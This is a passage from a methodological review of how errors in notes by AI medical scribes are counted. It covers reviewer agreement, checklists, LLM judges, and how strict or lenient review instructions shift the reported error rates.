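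Suki has a stake in this question because it is working on its own rubric. Its 2025 study also reported very high agreement on hallucinations, with an rWG of 0.94. But the low alpha in the Swiss study, which had no connection with Suki, supports the complaint about reliability. Marking sentences will not remove all disagreement, since Moramarco's reviewers marked individual statements and still disagreed.

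### Putting the criterion in writing

If reviewers disagree because each has their own idea of a good note, a written checklist should help, though how much depends on what it covers.

In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, Deschepper (2026) had 31 clinicians answer the same 94 yes-or-no questions about each of 30 summaries of discharge letters. Sixty-one questions were about layout, such as whether a required section was present, and the typical one had 96.8% agreement. The other 33 asked whether the content was correct and complete, and agreement fell to 83.9%. When reviewers also had to say what was wrong with the content, kappa was only 0.22.

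Reviewers agreed least on the medication questions, partly because the instructions were vague. They interpreted "show temporary medication" in different ways and marked the same summary differently. Overall marks did not differ significantly between general practitioners, hospital specialists and other professionals, but only two of the 31 reviewers were not physicians.

More specific lists have produced much better agreement. *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews* scored reports against 209 fixed items and reached a mean kappa of 0.80. *CARE* (2026) counted a sentence as omitted if it was important and the summary did not cover it. One clinician's omission labels matched another's with an F1 of 0.85 on hospital summaries and 0.72 on ACI-Bench consultations. Both scores are far above the 0.27 in Moramarco's study, although the two studies measured overlap in different units.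 Splitting "is anything missing?" into two smaller questions probably accounts for part of the gain.

A list can also be specific to one consultation. A 2022 proposal called consultation checklists has clinicians first write down what a note of that consultation should contain, and reviewers then check every draft against the list. Shah (2026), at the software company Canvas Medical, describes a larger effort in which 20 clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics, two for each of 823 cases. A clinician makes the hard judgement about what matters at the start, so whoever reads the drafts has a simpler question to answer.

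Writing checklists by hand is slow, so Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025), in *From Feedback to Checklists*, derived one from user feedback and data from more than 21,000 consultations recorded with a scribe already in use. When a language model applied the checklist to new notes, the results predicted human ratings better than those from a baseline checklist. However, a checklist built this way can miss faults that doctors don't notice, because they can't complain about them.

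According to Fox and colleagues, the checklist also covers one section at a time, so its designers dropped a question about completeness across sections. A checker that follows it would therefore miss some inconsistencies between sections, such as the knee note's unaddressed low mood.

### The PDSQI-9 and the effect of averaging

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) adapts the older scale for text that language models write. The new scale, the PDSQI-9, rates the summary of a patient's earlier notes that a doctor reads before a first appointment, rather than a scribe's note. It has nine items: cited, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and free of stigmatising language.

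The designers removed internal consistency as an item because they thought other items covered it, and their list of definitions places it under "synthesised". Physicians agreed poorly on the "synthesised" item, with an alpha of 0.31.

The headline reliability is much higher. Seven physicians completed 779 evaluations, and the intraclass correlation (ICC), another measure of agreement between raters, was 0.87. Alpha on the same ratings was 0.58. The two figures are compatible because this ICC describes the average of several raters and alpha describes something closer to a single rater. A standard formula connects them:

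reliability of the average of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater. With r = 0.57, five raters together have a reliability of 0.87. A hospital that has one physician rate each note should therefore expect a reliability of 0.57. The gap is wider for the accuracy item, at 0.79 for the average and 0.39 for alpha.

The test summaries may also have made agreement easier. Croxford and colleagues produced half of them with weaker models instructed to make mistakes, and reviewers can more easily agree that a summary is terrible than rank two decent ones. Averaging several reviewers' scores also takes a lot of time. The junior physicians took a median of 11 minutes per evaluation, so five of them would need about 90 hours in total to rate 100 summaries. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of two senior physicians on 48 summaries, so paying more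 for senior reviewers seems hard to justify.

### An LLM judge on the same scale

In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, the best language model judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, took 22 seconds per evaluation to apply the PDSQI-9. Its scores had an ICC of 0.82 with those of human raters, and the median difference was 0. That is close to what a panel of physicians achieves when rating the overall quality of summaries.

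A different judge, the open 2024 model Qwen 2.5 72B, did much worse at choosing between notes. Burn and colleagues had it rate the same discharge notes as their nine physicians, and its preferences between models matched a physician's 46% to 58% of the time, which is about chance level. The judge model, the language (German) and the documents all differed from the PDSQI-9 study, and any of these could explain the gap. The Swiss team also asked the judge to separate systems whose median scores were only a few points apart, which may also have contributed.

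High agreement on overall quality also doesn't show that a judge catches rare errors. In an example from *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, a judge misses five unsafe notes and wrongly flags five safe ones, so it agrees with clinicians on 90 of 100 notes. If 50 of the notes are unsafe, the judge catches 45 of them, but if only five are, it catches none.

The PDSQI-9 result has the same limit. It does not show that the judge lowered its accuracy score because of the error the physicians noticed. It also cannot show whether the judge detects contradictions between the history and the plan, because no item covers them separately. Anyone who wants to use an LLM judge to detect such contradictions has to test it on notes known to contain them.

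### Which tasks need a clinician?

| Task | Clinical training needed? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Check that age and sex stay the same | No | Evidence: Brake and Schaaf's two non-experts made fewer mistakes than the experts |
| Check that the side of the body stays the same | Probably not | Inference: it takes attention, plus a rule for unclear cases |
| Check that required sections are present | No | Inference from near-complete agreement among clinicians |
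| Find each statement in the transcript | Mostly not | Inference: Krishna's annotators reached a verdict on nearly every sentence |
| Look for a listed fact in the note | Probably not | Inference: the list already contains the medical judgement |
| Decide whether an inferred diagnosis is fair | Yes | Inference from cases such as digoxin |
| Decide whether a missing fact matters | Yes | Inference, and clinicians often disagree |
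| Decide whether the plan deals with the history | Yes | Limited evidence: non-experts failed far more notes than experts did |

Some errors look like differences in wording to anyone without clinical training. Suki's chief medical officer, Kevin Wang, gives the example of "latent tuberculosis", in which the infection is inactive but still present, and "previously treated tuberculosis", in which it is gone. A lay reader could easily accept one term in place of the other, although the treatment differs.

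Clinical training alone is not enough for the last three tasks. One physician working alone will miss errors, as the planted errors in patient messages suggest, and will judge the rest by a personal standard. The two doctors who reviewed MEDEC's texts differed by 8 percentage points in overall accuracy. A study that relies on clinical judgement therefore needs at least two clinicians per note, a written rule for judging it, and a report of how often they agreed before discussing their answers.

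Dividing the work between clinicians and trained annotators would cost less than a full review by clinicians. Clinicians would list the facts that a consultation's note must contain and the problems that its plan must address, and grade each by severity. Annotators would then check every draft against the list and send only the doubtful cases to the clinicians. This would suit a comparison of several scribes on the same consultations, because the clinicians would write each list once. None of the studies above has tested this arrangement against a full review by clinicians.

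Written rules will not settle every disagreement. Two careful doctors may never agree on whether a plan should mention a patient's passing remark about low mood. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends keeping such disagreement as information. A test set could record both verdicts and not penalize a checker for agreeing with either doctor.

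## How much does an error rate depend on how the errors were counted?

Reviewers who disagree about individual faults will also report different error rates for the same notes. Fox and colleagues measured this effect in *One note in three*, their August 2026 census of errors in notes from three commercial scribes. They counted the errors under one strict standard, then recounted a sample under other standards.

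### How the census worked

The three products wrote notes for the same 142 consultations. PriMock57 supplied 57 of these, ACI-Bench supplied 45, and the team wrote the other 40. One product wrote two notes per consultation, which brought the total to 565. The count had four steps:

1. Claude Opus 5 read each note beside its transcript twelve times. Eleven readings each looked for one kind of fault, such as a wrong dose, and the twelfth looked for anything else. Together they produced 13,678 candidate errors.
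2. The same model rated how important each candidate was. The team dropped the 7,780 with a low rating and kept 5,898.
3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each reviewed every remaining candidate with the full note and transcript, under instructions to refute it if they defensibly could.
4. A candidate counted as an error if both models upheld it. If they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided.

About one in ten candidates remained, 618 in total. At least one of these appeared in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3% (95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

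The 618 findings include many duplicates, because several readings could turn up the same error. When a model grouped findings that a single correction would fix, about 265 distinct errors remained. A cruder method, based on similar wording, gave 352 to 529. The share of notes with an error is the safer figure to quote, because duplicates do not affect it.

That share depends heavily on the consultations. It was 43.4% for PriMock57, 28.3% for ACI-Bench, and 18.3% and 13.5% for the two sets that the team wrote, so a different mixture would have changed the overall figure. The share also ranged from 21.3% to 42.3% across products, but Fox and colleagues decline to rank them, partly because one product received a text transcript while the other two worked from a recording.

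### What the scribes got wrong

Five groups account for more than half of the findings.

| Group | Findings | Distinct errors (estimate) | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication | 111 | 47 | 33 | Up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day became 500 mg four times a day |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 | A patient whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
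| Working diagnosis missing | 53 | 32 | 22 | The doctor suspected gastroenteritis, but the note gave only the advice |
| Invented dates | 44 | 20 | 17 | "Yesterday" became August 9, 2026 |
| History written up as an examination | 42 | 13 | 10 | A telephone consultation produced examination findings |

The allergy and medication errors included both omissions and unsupported additions. Some notes left out an allergy the patient had reported. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

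All 53 findings about missing diagnoses came from one product, in both of its note formats. These notes included instructions for the patient but not what the doctor thought was wrong, so a colleague could not see the reason for the plan. A checker can notice a missing assessment without the transcript, unlike most omissions.

The invented examinations are harder to spot. In one telephone call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but could not. The note still had a physical examination section describing the rash.

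Errors in names and dates are partly a product of the test, because none of the scribes had access to a patient record. If these are excluded, the share of notes with an error falls from 31.3% to 24.8%. The lower figure is only a rough estimate for a scribe connected to the record, which might avoid other errors too and might still get some names wrong.

### Changing only the instruction

Fox and colleagues then drew 115 of the notes, which had 1,295 candidates in total, and had Claude Opus 5 review those candidates again. They changed only the instruction, keeping the model, evidence and settings the same.

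Under the census's strict instruction, the model had to reject any candidate error that could pass as a paraphrase, a normal documentation habit, a justified inference or a clinically unimportant detail, and to reject when in doubt. Under the lenient instruction, it had to judge like an informal reviewer about to sign off the note, and uphold anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if it was minor or arguable.

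| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld (of 1,295) | Share upheld | Notes with an error | Omissions as share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 alone | Strict | 121 | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | Strict | 230 | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Full panel | Strict | 134 | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | Lenient | 1,023 | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

With the lenient instruction, the same model upheld more than eight times as many candidates and flagged nearly every note. It upheld all 134 that the panel had upheld and 889 more, so the two standards agree about the worst cases but differ on which less serious ones to count.

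The choice of model affected the headline error rate less than the instruction did, but still roughly doubled it. Under the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged 54.8% of the notes and Claude Opus 5 flagged 27.8%. Adding GPT-5.5 and a GPT-5.4 tiebreak to Claude Opus 5 raised the share of candidates upheld by only one percentage point, because GPT-5.4 usually agreed with Claude Opus 5. The census figure of 31.3% therefore mostly reflects how one model applied one instruction.

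The 96.5% figure is no closer to the truth. The sampled notes had about 11 candidates each. Suppose that none of a note's 11 candidates is a real error, and that a lenient reviewer wrongly upholds each one with a probability of 10%. If these mistakes are independent, then

chance of flagging the note = 1 − 0.9^11 ≈ 0.69

A thorough search followed by a lenient review will therefore flag most notes almost regardless of their quality. Claude Opus 5 had also proposed all the candidates, so in the lenient run it was reviewing its own proposals. It was the harsher of the two models under the strict instruction, which counts against favouritism, but no other model was tested with the lenient instruction.

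The standard also affected the comparison between products. The strict panel upheld a share of candidates 4.5 times as high for the worst product as for the best. Under the lenient instruction, the ratio was 1.2 and the two worst products swapped ranks.

Vendors have found similar effects in their own products, as Augnito did when it let its judge accept clinical inferences. Fox and colleagues also cite a 2026 preprint by Bergman and colleagues, all of whom work for the vendor they evaluated. It covers 385 consultations in five countries, each with an AI note and a clinician's note. A calibrated automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of the same notes. The software may have raised false alarms, the clinicians may have missed errors, or both. A company could report an error rate about four times higher or lower by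 publishing only one of these figures.

### Which errors survive a strict review

The census panel upheld some kinds of error far more often than others.

| Kind of error | Candidates | Upheld | Share upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measurement | 115 | 37 | 32.2% |
| Invented content | 395 | 97 | 24.6% |
| Statement attributed to the wrong person or source | 135 | 28 | 20.7% |
| Yes in place of no, or the reverse | 167 | 24 | 14.4% |
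| Left and right confused | 35 | 4 | 11.4% |
| Note contradicts itself | 341 | 26 | 7.6% |
| Omission | 1,284 | 78 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 46 | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility recorded as done or definite | 552 | 25 | 4.5% |

A reviewer can settle a question about a dose by finding the number in the transcript, but whether a missing detail counts as an omission depends on what a good note should contain. A model instructed to refute a reported omission can nearly always argue that the detail was unimportant.

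Self-contradictions should be easy to check because both statements are in the note. Their rate is probably low partly because many apparent contradictions can be explained, for example by a change of dose, and the panel had to accept any defensible explanation.

GPT-5.5 later reread 40 of the omission candidates that the panel had refused, to find out why:

- 17 concerned facts that did not matter enough.
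- 10 concerned facts that appeared somewhere else in the note.
- 9 concerned facts that this kind of note did not need.
- 3 were real omissions that the panel had wrongly refused.
- 1 concerned a fact that was never in the transcript.

The panel, like the fact pipeline, counted a fact as recorded if it appeared anywhere in the note. If each fact had been required to appear in its proper section, some of those ten would have counted as omissions.

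The effect of the standard is clearest for text under the wrong heading. On the sampled notes, the strict panel upheld 4.3% of these candidate errors and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. Misplaced text is usually worth moving, but a reviewer can nearly always defend leaving it where it is.

### Two clinicians who accepted nearly everything

Sebastian Fox, who also reviewed the omission test, judged 30 of the candidates without knowing which ones the panel had upheld. He accepted 20 of the 21 that it had upheld, or 95% (95% interval 77% to 99%), and all nine that it had refused. The first result, taken alone, suggests that few of the 618 findings are false alarms.

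Hannah Warren-Miell, a clinician with no other role in the study, judged 16 different candidates. She accepted all of them, including four that the panel had rejected.

Between them, the two clinicians accepted 45 of 46 candidates. The 13 refused candidates came from a group the panel had rated important, so many of them may be real errors that the strict instruction excluded. However, the team included no deliberately false candidates, so the results cannot distinguish a clinician who checks each claim carefully from one who tends to agree with whatever a program flags.

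Either explanation weakens the census. If the clinicians were right about the 13, the 1,697 important candidates the panel rejected probably included many real errors, and 31.3% is too low. If the clinicians were just being agreeable, the 95% figure is poor evidence that the findings are sound.

The clinicians in the vendor preprint instead had to find errors themselves, and they found them in few notes. "Checked by clinicians" can therefore describe two procedures with nearly opposite biases, and a study should state which one it used.

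### Five published audits

Other studies of machine-written notes used people to look for errors, and each one counted something different.

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, turned recordings of 11 real outpatient consultations into scripts. A researcher read the patient's lines and a medical resident read the doctor's while one of two commercial AI scribes ran. The residents reviewed 44 draft notes and found 127 errors; 31 of the notes (70%) contained at least one error.

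Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, tested a general chatbot that is now long out of date. They gave it transcripts of 14 simulated consultations, three times each, with a one-line instruction. Two clinical experts had listed the elements each note should contain, and two raters checked the 42 notes against the lists. They found an average of 23.6 errors per case. Only 53% of the elements were correct in all three versions of a note, so one run would not have reliably shown which elements the next would get right.

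Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, reused those 14 cases and lists to test five scribes between December 2024 and February 2025. On average, 26.3% of the listed elements were missing or wrong. The rate ranged from 16.7% for the best product to 46.1% for the worst, a free one.

Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis to answer a short survey about drafts from their own clinics. The physicians reported omissions in 18% of 356 notes and invented content in 11.5%. An omission was information that the physician personally would have included without the AI.

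The error rate that a vendor could accurately quote from this survey also depends on the severity threshold. At least one error with a severity above zero appeared in 32% of the notes, but only 5.3% had an error that the physician rated as a serious risk if nobody corrected it.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), at the vendor Tortus AI, counted errors by sentence in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had 50 doctors label 12,999 sentences of notes from 18 experimental set-ups. The doctors found invented content in 1.47% of the note sentences and omissions in 3.45% of the transcript sentences.

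These percentages look tiny beside the others, but the unit explains much of the difference. If invented content occurred at random in 1.47% of sentences, the chance that a 20-sentence note contained some would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^20 ≈ 0.26

The same notes could therefore have an error rate of 1.5% per sentence and 26% per note. Real errors probably cluster in certain notes, which would lower the per-note rate. The omission rate is further complicated by its denominator, which includes all the small talk and repetition that no note should record.

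| Study | Texts | Who looked for errors | Main rate | Omissions as share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 44 notes, 2 scribes | Residents who had acted out the consultation | 70% of notes | 83% and 54% |
| Kernberg and colleagues | 42 notes by ChatGPT-4 | Raters with a checklist | 23.6 errors per case | 86.3% |
| Anderson and colleagues | 70 notes, 5 scribes | Graders with the same checklists | 26.3% of listed elements | 76.3% |
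| Taylor and colleagues | 356 notes, 1 scribe | Physicians who had seen the patient | 18% of notes had an omission | 45% of reported errors |
| Asgari and colleagues | 12,999 sentences, 18 set-ups | 50 doctors | 1.47% of note sentences invented | Not comparable |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes, 3 scribes | Language models told to refute | 31.3% of notes | 23.1% |

Some studies use even broader units. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* recorded only whether each of six products made a given kind of error at least once, and found omissions in all six. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%.

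### Why omissions are 23% of errors in one study and 86% in another

Part of the spread comes from how reviewers search. A grader with a checklist marks every missing element as an omission, but has to notice invented statements without help from the list. This favours omissions, which made up 76% and 86% of errors in the two studies that used checklists.

The census panel did the reverse, upholding 24.6% of the candidates for invented content but only 6.1% of those for omissions. If it had upheld omissions at the higher rate, they would have made up about 44% of the findings instead of 23%. The share of omissions also depended on the reviewing model. Under the same strict instruction, omissions were 22.3% of the errors that Claude Opus 5 upheld and 33.9% of those that GPT-5.5 upheld.

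The studies also used different error categories. Biro and colleagues had one for irrelevant or misplaced text, which the two checklist studies lacked. It accounted for 25% of one product's errors and 6% of the other's. Without that category, omissions would make up 72% and 89% of the two products' errors instead of 54% and 83%, so the gap would shrink from 29 percentage points to 17.

Some of the remaining gap may be a real difference between the products, since the same reviewers classified the errors from both. But the evidence is weak, because the 127 errors came from only 11 scripts and the study's significance test treated them as independent, although several often came from the same note.

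Anderson and colleagues used the same checklist and graders for all five products and found much less variation. Their published averages imply that omissions made up between 74% and 80% of each product's errors, even though the worst product had nearly three times the error rate of the best.

Products can still differ in what they leave out. All the census findings about missing diagnoses came from a single scribe. Omissions also depend on the information a product receives. A scribe with a camera, for example, can read the label on a box of tablets that nobody reads aloud. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used video of simulated conversations about a patient's medicines. The scribe made 46 errors in 2,160 items of information, and only 10 of them (22%) were omissions.

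No study has separated these causes, because none has applied several of the published methods to the same notes. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) also found that omissions were the most common error across seven products. Omissions are probably the most common fault in scribe notes, but a figure such as 76% depends on both the products and the checklist.

In its one near match with an earlier study, the census found an omission in 15.4% of notes, compared with the 18% that Taylor and colleagues reported. Both studies divided by the number of notes, which makes the comparison fairer than most. But busy physicians judging their own drafts and a panel of models instructed to refute are such different methods that the match could easily be a coincidence.

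### What a published rate must state

NHS England tells organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but it does not provide a standard for measuring it. Before anyone compares two such rates, each should come with the following information:

- The unit: errors per note, per sentence or per listed fact, or the share of notes with at least one error.
- The consultations: how many there were, where they came from, and whether the scribe heard audio and had the patient's record.
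- The kinds of error that the reviewers looked for. The census did not search for wrong drug codes or stigmatising language, so its results do not show that these are rare.
- The exact rule for counting an error, including any severity threshold. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor whose figure of 90.2% for captured information treats a missing item as a defect only if it is major or critical.
- Whether a fact in the wrong section counts as missing.
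- Who applied the rule, whether they searched for errors or confirmed ones already flagged, and how often they agreed. If a language model did it, the report should name the version and show how much the rate changes on a second run. The census panel ran only once.
- The rate for notes that clinicians wrote for the same consultations, counted in the same way. The census has no such comparison.

Two separate studies will rarely match on all of these points. A hospital choosing between scribes can avoid the problem by running every product on the same consultations and checking all the notes with the same method, under both a strict and a lenient rule in case the ranking changes. The search and review for the census cost about $530 in model fees, and the team has published its instructions and code. The sample has to be large enough to separate the products. With 115 notes, the interval around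 the census rate ran from 20.5% to 36.6%, which is too wide to distinguish two products that differ by ten percentage points.
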